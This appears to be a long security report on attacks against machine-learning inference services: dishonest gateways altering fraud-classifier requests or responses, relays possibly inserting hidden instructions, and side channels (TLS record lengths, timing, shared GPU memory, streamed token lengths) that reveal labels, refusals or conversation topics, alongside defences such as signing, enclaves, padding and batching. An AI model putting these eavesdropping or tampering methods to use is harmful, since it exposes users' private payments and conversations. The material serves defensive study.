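| | Correct labels | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring company's records | 90% | 50% |
| Labels the bank receives | 80% | 0% |

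The bank will learn of the fraud when the cardholder complains, and will probably blame the model. Comparing the two companies' records for the same payment would expose the change if the accomplice cannot edit both. But by then the laptop may be gone. Routine test payments might not expose the change, because an attacker can choose which responses to alter. Xie and colleagues describe routers that are triggered by a particular keyword or number of requests, and the accomplice could similarly alter only the responses for one delivery address.

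The accomplice could also alter the request. If the gateway changes the price from €900 to €9, the genuine model scores a different purchase and its answer arrives unchanged. Some relays may add material to requests. Five that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than the official service counted for identical requests. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the extra tokens were hidden instructions or inflated accounting.

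### What each remedy leaves open

The obvious remedy is to use TLS on every connection, including those behind the gateway. TLS adds some delay, mainly during the key exchange that opens a new connection, so NVIDIA's *Best Practices*, a guide for its speech services, recommends keeping a connection open for repeated requests. The client must also check the server's certificate. NVIDIA's *TLS Configuration*, which covers connections inside another of its serving systems, describes a setting that disables this check and is meant only for local development. If the check stays disabled in normal use, the client may send encrypted data to an impostor.

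With mutual authentication, each machine proves its identity to the other, so an unknown machine on the internal network cannot simply connect and request data. Vespa offers this to fix the open defaults. NVIDIA made a narrower fix to one of the programs affected by ShadowMQ, adding to each message a code computed with a secret key. The code lets the recipient detect a forgery but does not hide the contents. These measures do not protect against a trusted machine that an attacker has taken over, or a gateway whose operator is dishonest.

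A signed response would expose changes by a dishonest gateway, but the signature needs to cover the payment details and a number used only once, as well as the score. Otherwise the accomplice could alter the request or attach yesterday's signed "legitimate" to today's laptop purchase. Signing does not keep the score secret, and it requires an honest signer. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that no LLM provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

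Attested hardware removes the gateway operator's access to readable data. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that ends the user's TLS session inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read or modify. The hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the program loaded in the enclave. A small program on the user's side compares this fingerprint with the expected one and sends the request only if they match. The part of AEGIS that handles readable data is 851 lines of code, short enough for outsiders to inspect.

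In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had defined and added about six milliseconds to each request. That delay is small for a chatbot but might matter to a bank that has only milliseconds to approve a payment. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and can make a request fail. Xie and colleagues also assume that the provider is honest, and they leave out attacks that extract data from the enclave through physical or processor side channels. Somebody still has to check that the program is safe, because a matching fingerprint shows only which program is running.

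Wu and colleagues describe several other methods that try to establish that a particular model produced a particular output. SVIP uses some of the model's internal values and a secret test to check which model ran. AFTUNE checks sampled parts of the computation inside trusted hardware, which should take less computation than checking everything but could miss a change in the parts it doesn't sample. These methods need the provider's cooperation and extra computation. By themselves, they don't protect the answer after it leaves the model, so a bank would need a signature too.

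| Remedy | Stops reading on the network? | Catches changes by a dishonest gateway? | Catches a substituted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS on every connection | Yes, except size and timing | No | No |
| Mutual authentication, added to TLS | Yes, except size and timing | No | No |
| Signed request and response | No | Yes | Only if the signer is honest |
| Attested gateway | Yes, except size and timing | Yes | At the gateway, but not at the provider |
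| Proof of computation | No | Not by itself | Yes, within the limits of the check |

None of these remedies detects a wrong answer caused by a crafted input. Even a proof of computation would confirm only that the bank's chosen model gave the thief's disguised purchase a score of 0.1.

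## How can the answer of a classifier be read through encryption?

TLS does not hide the length or timing of messages. If either differs between a classifier's possible answers, an observer can tell the answers apart without decrypting anything.

### Reading a label from its length

Suppose the fraud-scoring service returns only a label, so the body of its response is either `{"label":"fraud"}` or `{"label":"legitimate"}`. At one byte per character, the first is 17 bytes long and the second is 22.

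TLS sends data in units called records. In version 1.3, as *TLS 1.3 Record Protocol* explains, a record has a plaintext header followed by an encrypted body, which holds the content, its type and optional padding. The header takes 5 bytes and the type takes 1. The usual ciphers add a 16-byte code that lets the recipient detect tampering. Without padding, then:

record length = content + 5 + 1 + 16 = content + 22

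A "fraud" record is 39 bytes long and a "legitimate" record is 44. The observer can tell them apart from the readable header alone, which gives the length of the rest of the record (34 bytes for "fraud" and 39 for "legitimate").

The calculation assumes that the service doesn't compress its responses, that each response travels in its own record, and that the responses are otherwise equally long. The last assumption often fails, but an observer may still be able to infer the label. If the service also prints a score with one to four decimal places, the length varies by up to 3 bytes. The labels differ in length by 5 bytes, so the longest "fraud" response is still shorter than the shortest "legitimate" one. A free-text reason for each decision would make the lengths vary much more, and the two ranges could overlap.

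Under these assumptions, the observer is always right and needs no special access or preparation. Even someone who didn't know the wording of the labels could guess that the rarer length means fraud.

The length does not reveal whose payment it was. One connection may carry payments from thousands of customers, so the observer has to match a record to a person in some other way, such as by knowing when that person paid. Sending payments in batches hides more. If the bank submits 100 payments together and gets 100 labels back in one response, each fraud label shortens the response by 5 bytes, so the observer can work out how many payments the service flagged, but not which ones.

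### Making the lengths equal

The simplest remedy is to choose labels of the same length. If the service writes "legit" instead of "legitimate", both bodies are 17 bytes long and both records are 39. Other fields need a fixed width too, so a score of 0.9 would become 0.9000.

Padding can also make the records the same length, without changing the labels. The sender adds zeros inside the encrypted part of the record, where an observer can't tell them from content. Five zeros would bring a "fraud" record up to 44 bytes. Rounding every record up to a common size is more practical. If the content, type and padding together always fill 64 bytes, both records are 85 bytes long, and small changes to the response don't make their lengths differ again.

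Not all software makes padding easy. Botan, a cryptographic library, sets the amount of padding according to a policy, but the Linux kernel's own TLS code did not support padding in March 2026, when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed adding it in random amounts.

Adding random padding hides the label less well than padding every record to a fixed size. Suppose the sender adds between 0 and 10 bytes, with each amount equally likely. "Fraud" records then range from 39 to 49 bytes and "legitimate" records from 44 to 54. Any record shorter than 44 bytes or longer than 49 still reveals its label, which happens 5 times in 11 (about 45%) for either label. With up to 255 bytes of padding, the figure falls to about 2%, but the sender transmits far more padding than data.

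### When the model explains its answer

Companies that use a language model as a classifier often ask it to explain each label, partly so that people can check its work. The explanation adds a sentence or a paragraph after the label, so equal-length labels are no longer enough to hide the answer.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found in *Time Will Tell* (2024) that language models tend to explain one label at greater length than the other. When they asked Google's Gemma2-9B whether two arguments about the death penalty made the same point, it wrote more if its answer was "not similar". An observer who can estimate the length of the explanation can therefore guess the label.

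Zhang and colleagues measure length in tokens, which a language model produces one at a time. Some services send each token as soon as it is ready, so an observer can count them. (The next section covers this kind of streaming, which can even give away the topic of a conversation, as in *Whisper Leak* (2025).) Other services send the whole response at the end. The observer can then use the waiting time instead, because each token takes roughly as long to produce as the last:

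T ∝ n

Here T is the time the model takes and n is the number of tokens in its response.

The attacker is an on-path observer who knows what task the model is doing and can use the same application as an ordinary customer. The attack starts with a profiling phase. The attacker submits 200 inputs, 100 for each class, and records the label and the token count of every response. Since longer inputs can also lead to longer responses, the attacker fits a threshold that depends on the input:

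threshold = α × (input length in bytes) + β

The attacker chooses α and β to get the highest value of

(P₁ + P₂)/2 − θ × |P₁ − P₂|

where P₁ and P₂ are the precision of the guesses for each class, and θ is set to 0.5. The second term penalises a threshold that works for only one class. Precisions of 90% and 50% have the same average as 72% and 68%, but the first pair scores 50% and the second 68%.

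During the attack, the observer notes the length of another user's request and checks whether the response is longer or shorter than the threshold for that length. Suppose profiling gave α = 0.1 and β = 60. A request of 300 bytes would have a threshold of 0.1 × 300 + 60 = 90 tokens, so a response of 110 tokens would suggest the class with the longer explanations.

### How often the guess is right

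Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on all 12 two-class tasks in a public collection called Natural Instructions. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence was a question, whether a social media post was deliberately offensive, and whether a summary matched a product review. None involved medical or financial decisions, although the researchers give medical diagnosis as an example of what could leak.

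Each prompt included a few worked examples with explanations. The researchers varied these explanations between one and three sentences because a model tends to imitate its examples. The success rate in the table is the precision averaged over the two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. All results are for prompts with three examples per class.

| Attacker measures | Model | Explanations in the examples | Tasks | Success rate |
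|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Gemma2-9B | One sentence for both classes | 12 | 63.1% |
| Tokens | Gemma2-9B | Three sentences for both classes | 12 | 66.7% |
| Tokens | Gemma2-9B | Unequal, against the model's own tendency | 12 | 55% |
| Tokens | Gemma2-9B | Unequal, in line with the model's own tendency | 12 | 79.2% |
| Tokens | GPT-4o | Unequal, in line with the model's own tendency | 5 | 86.9% |
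| Time | Gemma2-9B | Unequal, in line with the model's own tendency | 12 | 75.8% |

With balanced examples, the leak is modest, and a guess is right about two times in three. Some tasks leaked more (over 75%), while recognising encouraging comments stayed near 50% whatever the examples. Unequal examples made a much bigger difference, so a developer who happens to write fuller explanations for one class could create much of the leak without noticing. The 86.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because it comes from five selected tasks with examples that widened the gap.

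Model size had no consistent effect. On the same five tasks, the smaller GPT-4o mini leaked more (93.1%) than GPT-4o, but the smaller of two Llama models leaked less than the larger. Making the models' wording more random hardly reduced the leakage.

The timing results depend on who runs the model. On the researchers' own machine, time and token count were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.987, where 1 is perfect), so measuring time worked almost as well as counting tokens. For GPT-4o, which they accessed over the internet, the correlation was only 0.370. Network delay varied by roughly 30%, but the time per token could more than double, probably because of other customers' requests.

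To correct for this, the attacker sent their own request every minute and measured the delay before the first token and the time for each later token, taking the median of the last five measurements of each. With these corrections, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 74.7% of the time, averaged over five days. On the fifth day, the corrections raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

These timing figures may understate the risk on an ordinary connection. An observer who can time a response can usually also see its length in bytes, which rises with the length of the explanation and doesn't depend on server load. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can see this length, but don't use it against classifiers. Their timing results therefore matter most for services that pad their responses.

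A related attack on translation uses the length in bytes. Languages differ in how many bytes they need per token and in how long a translation is relative to the original. From these two ratios, an observer could identify the target language of a translation model called Tower in 48.0% of cases after one request and 82.5% after 50. More requests help because a user often translates into the same language repeatedly. Bank payments are different because each payment gets its own label, so an observer can't average over many payments to learn about one.

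GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 all date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The closest recent evidence concerns users' prompts rather than a classifier's answers. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), researchers used the encrypted responses of cloud language models to identify which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, and were right 67.37% of the time, against about 17% for random guessing. The traffic of recent services therefore still carries information about what users are doing, but this doesn't establish that an observer could tell "fraud" from "legitimate".

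### Timing an image classifier

A service that sends labels of equal length and no explanations can still take longer to reach some answers than others. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shukla, Alam and colleagues traced one such difference to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They extended the work in *Whispering MLaaS* (2023).

The cause was max pooling, a step that many image classifiers use to shrink a grid of numbers. It slides a small window across the grid and keeps the largest number at each position. PyTorch's code checked the numbers in a window one at a time and updated its record whenever it found a larger one. It made four updates for a window holding 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order but only one for 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the first window took slightly longer, although the result was 4 both times. Pictures of cats and trucks produce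 different patterns of numbers, so they also took different amounts of time on average.

The researchers timed their own small network on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). On one of the two processors they tried, timing separated 42 of the 45 possible pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and 4,222 of the 4,950 pairs in CIFAR-100. For five well-known networks, timing separated only 56% to 76% of the CIFAR-10 pairs, possibly because the networks' other calculations added noise.

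They then trained a second classifier to guess the class from the timings. For the small network, it was right 99.35% of the time when the victim's program ran alone, 91% with four programs running, and 83% with eight.

The attacker needs much more access than a network observer has. In the 2023 version, the attacker logs in as an ordinary user to the server that runs the model. A script monitors the public list of running programs and times the victim's program from when it appears until it ends. Commercial inference services normally let customers submit inputs but not log in to the machine.

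The success rates also refer to large batches rather than single pictures. For the 99.35% result, each guess used 100 pictures of the same class, and the researchers had timed each picture 500 times. In the tests with several programs, the victim classified one class of picture 1,000 times in a row. Shukla and colleagues defend this by pointing to customers who submit batches, such as a clinic that sends all its patients' Covid data once a day. But that batch would contain both positive and negative cases, and a bank's batch of payments would also be mixed. The attack can't handle mixed batches.

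The fix made PyTorch do the same work for every number. The new code, six lines instead of four, always stores both the current number and the largest so far, then picks one. The attacker's accuracy fell from 99.35% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing, and each classification took about 1 to 2 milliseconds longer. Shukla and colleagues caution that other operations still leak information, though those leaks are harder to exploit.

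They reported the problem to Meta, PyTorch's developer, in January 2022. A month later, Meta accepted it as a valid issue and said that its team might make changes, but that the report fell "below the bar for a monetary reward". That judgement is understandable given how much access the attack requires, but it is less reassuring for hospitals or laboratories whose users share a server.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes another attack, this one on networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The number skipped depends on the input, and an attacker can use the resulting time differences to predict the class. Making a model faster on easy inputs may therefore reveal its answers. A later section covers how timing can also help an attacker craft adversarial inputs.

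### Counting events inside the processor

Processors count low-level events such as cache misses, which occur when a program needs data that is not in fast memory. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, compared these counts for four classes of handwritten digits and four classes of photographs. The number of cache misses differed measurably between every pair of classes in both sets. The number of branches in the program differed measurably for only one or two of the six pairs in each set.

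A difference between averages does not mean that an attacker can classify a single picture, and Alam and Mukhopadhyay did not try to. Their method also needs administrator rights, and an attacker with those rights could probably read the prediction directly from the server's memory. They present the method as a test that an evaluator can run before a model goes into use, where needing those rights is not a problem.

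### A neighbour on another GPU

Cloud companies often rent separate graphics processors (GPUs) in one server to different customers, but the GPUs share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that one customer can use this shared memory to estimate how much another customer's language model is writing.

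A program on the attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own piece of main memory and times each read, without accessing the victim's data. Some models don't fit on their GPU and keep part of their data in main memory. While such a model generates text, it continually sends data there, and the attacker's reads slow down by a few billionths of a second. The reads speed up again when the model finishes, so the length of the slow period indicates the length of the response.

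Song and colleagues calibrated the attack on one run of the victim's program and tried it on new ones. When they set the length of each response, the attacker's estimates ranked the responses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the model's output determined the length instead, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker couldn't tell where one response ended and the next began. The attack worked on only six of nine new runs of the three larger models.

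The researchers also tried to tell whether a model had refused a request, which is close to reading a two-class label. For a small Qwen model, their accuracy, averaged over refusals and answers, was 95.5%. For a larger one, two runs reached 65% and 82%, and a third failed. The attack revealed nothing about refusals by Mistral-7B, because that model rarely refused and wrote long answers even to forbidden questions.

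Nobody has yet combined this channel with the explanation lengths that Zhang and colleagues studied. In principle, if a model writes longer explanations for "fraud", a neighbour could use the channel to guess its label. Padding the network traffic wouldn't prevent this, since the neighbour isn't watching the network. But the attack would depend on two uncertain steps, making it less reliable than an attack with one, and the conditions are narrow. Song and colleagues detected nothing from a common production system, vLLM with an add-on called LMCache, which wrote to main memory in short bursts.

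### How realistic are the assumptions?

All these attacks except the one on record lengths depend on conditions that are easier to arrange in a laboratory than at a bank.

An observer will often know a classifier's task from the server's address, for example when the server only scores payments. The task is harder to identify on general-purpose services, but *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* reports that an observer can also use encrypted responses to identify which of ten language models is in use, with 95.67% accuracy. An attacker could therefore learn which model to profile, and sometimes what kind of work it is doing.

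Profiling is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, but the attacker has to profile the actual application, with the same hidden instructions and examples. At the bank, the attacker would have to become another customer of the scoring company or work for one of its customers. The thief at the checkout can't submit 200 test payments and see how each one is labeled.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the server handles one request at a time, which was true of the models they ran themselves, but busy services process many requests together to save money. *NetEcho* (2025) notes that batching and other optimisations make tokens leave the server in groups instead of steadily one at a time. Zhang and colleagues expect the total time to remain roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and their result for GPT-4o, a commercial service, supports this. Overlapping requests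 are a worse problem for the GPU attack. Song and colleagues could no longer separate responses that came a second or less apart, and with two requests running at once they detected only two periods of activity for sixty requests.

An unstable network matters less than the server, which caused most of the variation for GPT-4o. The attacker can correct for the server's variation, but only by sending requests throughout the attack. In the experiment, the program that sent these requests was also in the same city as the user.

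The most serious problem for an attacker at the bank is that fraud is rare, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of both classes. In the earlier example, the service flags 1,079 of 100,000 payments. An attack that is right 87% of the time for either label, about as good as the best GPT-4o result in the table, would correctly pick out 939 of the flagged payments but wrongly pick out 12,860 of the others. Only about 7% of its "fraud" guesses would be right, far too few to accuse anyone. The attack would be more useful against a service whose answers are evenly split, or against someone whose payment the attacker already suspects.

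Guessing from record lengths doesn't have this weakness, because the guess is always right as long as the assumptions hold. Record length is therefore the most dangerous of these leaks for the bank. It is also the simplest and the easiest to close.

### Hiding the time as well

A service can hide its response times from anyone watching the network by holding every response until a fixed deadline. The deadline has to allow for the slowest answer, so the added delay depends on how much response times vary. For a fraud model that always answers within 10 milliseconds, the added delay is at most 10 milliseconds, but it is longer for language models. Zhang and colleagues estimated that delaying translations to match the slowest language would add 93% to the response time for Tower, but only about 13% for two models whose translation times differ less between languages.

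Asking the model to write explanations of a fixed length adds less overhead but is unreliable. On three tasks that leaked badly, changing "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" reduced the attacker's success against GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but success against Gemma2-9B rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%. A developer could instead choose examples that work against the model's tendency. This reduced the attacker's average success against Gemma2-9B to 55%, although it was still 75% on one task.

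A bank could avoid most of the problem by separating the label from the explanation. The models in these tests give the label first, so the service could send it immediately in a fixed-length record and store the explanation for the analysts. The bank would still have to pad the explanation when an analyst downloads it.

None of this stops another customer on the same server, who can measure how long the model runs rather than when its response leaves. Song and colleagues found two defences that reduced such an attacker to guessing. The cloud company can place customers who don't trust each other on GPUs with separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory. Alternatively, the victim's program can keep accessing a constant 256 megabytes of memory, whatever it is doing. The researchers have not measured how much the second defence would slow down a real service.

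## How much can an eavesdropper learn from streamed answers, and what stops it?

A chatbot usually streams its answer, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. Streaming spares the user a wait of several seconds, but it also gives an on-path observer much more to measure. A response that arrives in one piece has only one length and one duration, though these may already reveal a classifier's label, whereas a 400-token response streamed one token at a time can have 400 lengths and 399 time gaps between tokens.

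Suppose the bank's customers can ask a chatbot why a payment failed, and one reply begins "Your card is blocked." A typical tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, attaches each space to the word after it, so the tokens are 4, 5, 3, 8 and 1 characters long. Encryption adds the same number of bytes to every message, so the five messages, one per token, still differ in length exactly as the tokens do.

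Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed how to recover these lengths. If each message carries only the newest token, the observer subtracts the fixed overhead, h:

tᵢ = mᵢ − h

Here tᵢ is the length of token i and mᵢ is the length of the message that carries it. An attacker can learn h by using the service as an ordinary customer and inspecting their own traffic. Some services instead resent the whole answer so far with every new token, in which case the observer subtracts the previous message:

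tᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁

Of the 16 services that Weiss and colleagues checked, 11 leaked token lengths, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

### From token lengths to text

Lengths alone leave a huge number of possible texts. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "She has a" and then names two things, one with a four-letter noun and one with a five-letter noun. English has enough such nouns to complete the sentence in nearly 800,000 ways.

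The attack works because chatbots write predictably. It uses T5, an older language model, retrained on more than half a million ChatGPT answers to translate sequences of token lengths into English. The attack first splits the sequence into rough sentences at one-character tokens, which are almost always punctuation. One copy of the model guesses the first sentence, and another guesses each later sentence, using the guess for the previous one as context. Each copy produces several candidates, and the program keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

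The researchers scored each guess with a program that rates how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a guess as having the right topic if it scored above 0.5. The table shows their results on 10,000 GPT-4 answers.

| Part of the answer | Right topic (above 0.5) | Very close (above 0.9) | Identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

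In the abstract, Weiss and colleagues report that their attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and found the topic of 55%, but both figures match the table row for the openings of responses. In the published version, they give 27% and 53%, after removing test questions that closely resembled training questions. The attack rarely reconstructed a whole answer accurately.

The test for whether a reconstruction has the right topic is also lenient. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it warned that alcohol can harm sleep patterns, where the original sentence said liver function. An observer would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but would be wrong about which problem.

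On live traffic, the attack succeeded on about 18% to 53% of answer openings. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs and so hid their individual lengths. The attack, trained only on GPT-4's answers, also worked on Microsoft's Copilot 30% to 41% of the time. A version trained on ordinary web text succeeded only 5% of the time, so most of the attack's success came from learning the chatbot's writing style.

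### Recognising one topic

An observer may be able to learn what a conversation is about without reading its text. In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering.

They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. Random extra spaces made every request unique, so the service could not reuse a stored answer. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They recorded the sizes and timing of all the encrypted responses.

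They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step; and an adapted version of the small language model DistilBERT. In each trial, they kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings they had not seen.

Each classifier's score is the area under the curve that plots its precision against its recall as the alarm threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score a little under 50% on this data, because almost half the responses were about money laundering.

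McDonald and Bar Or report that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table lists only 13 at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71.2%. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the score was 100.0% using sizes alone and at most 64.3% using timing alone.

The classifiers scored high, but on an easy version of the problem. The target questions were all much alike and the others ranged from rainbows to job interviews, so the classifiers rarely had to separate money laundering from a related subject such as tax evasion, which a bank's compliance staff would also ask about.

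### Finding one conversation in 10,000

Because few real conversations are about money laundering, McDonald and Bar Or projected how the attack would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at recalls of 5% to 20%, so an observer would miss most target conversations but raise no false alarms. For eight of these models, precision was still 100% at 50% recall. Microsoft wrote in its announcement that a government agency could "reliably identify users asking questions about specific sensitive topics".

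The test itself did not contain such a mixture. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that raise an alarm, the projection is:

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

If a test produces no false alarms, this formula gives 100% precision, however small the test. But a true rate slightly above zero could easily produce no false alarms in a few thousand conversations. After n trials without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test, f could still be as high as 0.026%. At 10% recall, precision could then be as low as:

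0.1 / (0.1 + 10,000 × 0.00026) ≈ 4%

The real test was probably smaller. McDonald and Bar Or don't state how many unrelated questions it contained, and their description of the data split assigns all of them to training and validation. But their projections suggest that the test contained 2,343. Four models have a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, and four others have 2.3% at 10% recall. One false alarm among that many unrelated conversations would produce both figures, and 2,343 is 20% of 11,716, the same share that they held out from the target questions. If the test was that size, a single false alarm would lower the projected precision at 10% recall from 100% to 2.3%.

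The table shows what a test without false alarms can establish at 10% recall, if there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target.

| Unrelated conversations tested | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | Lowest precision consistent with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,343 | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 11,716 | 0.026% | 4% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 50% |

These are worst cases, and the true precision may be much higher, but the experiment was far too small to show that it is near 100%. McDonald and Bar Or say they extrapolated the figures from the test set and recommend interpreting them conservatively. Microsoft likewise warns in its announcement that the volume and diversity of the data limit the estimates. The researchers collected roughly 109,000 unrelated responses for one model, GPT-4o, but they used them to show that the attack improves with more training data, not to measure rare false alarms.

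The attack could be useful even with low precision. If an observer monitored 100,000 unrelated conversations and ten about money laundering, a false-alarm rate of 0.026% and a recall of 10% would produce about 27 alarms, one of them correct. A police force could investigate 27 people, and repeated alarms about the same person would narrow the list further. Being investigated would be serious for the 26 innocent people.

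### Timing, bursts and newer models

An eavesdropper can learn from timing even when sizes reveal nothing. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a February 2026 blog post by Schneier, collects the abstracts of Whisper Leak and two papers on techniques that speed up language models. One technique is speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model checks them together. Predictable passages pass the check more often, so more tokens arrive at once. By watching these groups, researchers identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with 77.6% to 100% accuracy, depending on the drafting method. When the answers were worded more randomly, accuracy for the EAGLE method fell from 77.6% to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

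More recently, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026) covered 60,000 interactions with ten models. Its main results were 97.7% accuracy for identifying the model and 76.7% for identifying the kind of prompt. The previous section's figure of about 67%, for prompts the classifier had not seen in training, is a better guide to what an observer would achieve.

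The 60,000 interactions contain only 60 different prompts, ten of each kind, which the researchers sent 100 times to every model. The design is also closed-world. The right answer is always one of the candidates, so the observer never has to recognize a conversation that matches none of them, but real traffic contains many other models and subjects. The researchers ran downloaded models on their own server, so the results don't directly measure commercial services.

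The benchmark is more useful for showing what a defence has to hide. Bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, gave the strongest clues to the model. Burst measurements alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.7% for all measurements together. Removing the separate packet-size measurements did not change accuracy. A service that disguises individual packet sizes but leaves bursts unchanged may therefore still reveal which model it runs.

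*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, explains why even a network's owner might avoid this kind of analysis. The analysis needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the user or program responsible. An outsider would face the same difficulties without the owner's access to the network.

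### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds a string of random length to each message. Batching holds tokens back and sends several together. Packet injection mixes in dummy packets at random times. The scores in the table are again areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Defence | Model | Without | With | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
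| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Live traffic |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulated on recorded traffic |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulated on recorded traffic |

All three improvements look small, partly because the researchers chose a model that was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk. Injection lowered the size-based score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%.

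Padding each token separately hides the length of a long answer poorly, because the random amounts average out. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 32 bytes to each token, chosen uniformly. This hides the length of a single four- or five-character token well. Over 400 tokens, however, the padding adds about 6,400 bytes, give or take 190, to roughly 1,800 bytes of text. An observer who subtracts the expected 6,400 can estimate the length of the text to within about 10%. Padding every message to the same size would prevent this, but the number of messages and the gaps between them would remain visible. Classifiers that used only timing reached best scores of 58% to 85%, depending on the model, which is a rough indication of how much would still leak.

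Batching adds no data but makes the text appear in small jumps. In the September 2026 benchmark, the typical gap between response packets was 19 to 52 milliseconds. If each packet carries one token, the first token in a batch of five waits about 80 to 210 milliseconds for the other four, which most readers would tolerate. Batching doesn't protect every model equally. Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% against them. It scored 83.5% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 at a time.

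Dummy packets don't delay the text, but they double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or consider this acceptable because providers usually care less about network capacity than about delay or computing power.

### What providers deployed

Cloudflare responded to the attack by Weiss and colleagues by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. After McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure put the random text in a field named "obfuscation", and Mistral used one named "p". Some providers declined to make changes, and several did not reply. All the attack results in Whisper Leak predate these fixes, so they don't describe the current services of the companies that deployed them.

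Microsoft says that it checked Azure's padding and found that the attack is no longer a practical risk. That may be right, but the fall in the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% doesn't demonstrate it. The test contained a far higher proportion of target conversations than real traffic does, and Whisper Leak gives no projected precision for the padded service. Scores also varied between data collections. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% against the same Azure model without padding, which is lower than its later score with padding. The effect of padding can therefore be judged only by comparing scores within the later collection.

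Independent tests of the deployed fixes appear scarce. The September 2026 benchmark measured how far rewording the prompt or changing the model's randomness disguises which model is answering, but it did not test padding or batching. *NetEcho*, from October 2025, comes closest. In it, Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and judged only one to be well protected, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves. These chatbots combine batching with padding, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes.

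For the other six, the researchers trained classifiers to tell apart ten topics in medical or legal conversations. Using sizes and timing, the classifiers identified the right topic 73% to 98% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The lowest figure was for medical conversations through OpenAI's programming interface, which at the time grouped tokens but, according to the researchers, did not pad them.

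They also found that a provider's defence may not protect the end user. If the bank builds its customer chatbot on a provider's padded interface, the padding protects only the connection between the provider and the bank's server. That server removes the padding and streams the text to the customer over a new connection, often one token at a time, so someone on the customer's Wi-Fi can see the original token lengths. In the tests, a chatbot built on GPT-4o leaked the medical topic 92.0% of the time, against 73.0% for the provider's own interface. The bank therefore has to add padding or batching to its own connection, but many popular tools for building chatbots don't support this.

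NetEcho also tries to reconstruct whole conversations. The attacker first sends many questions to the same application and stores each answer with its traffic pattern. For a victim's conversation, the program retrieves stored examples with similar patterns, then has a language model write an answer whose tokens fit the observed lengths. Another model guesses the question. The attacker can submit that guess, compare the resulting traffic with the victim's and try again.

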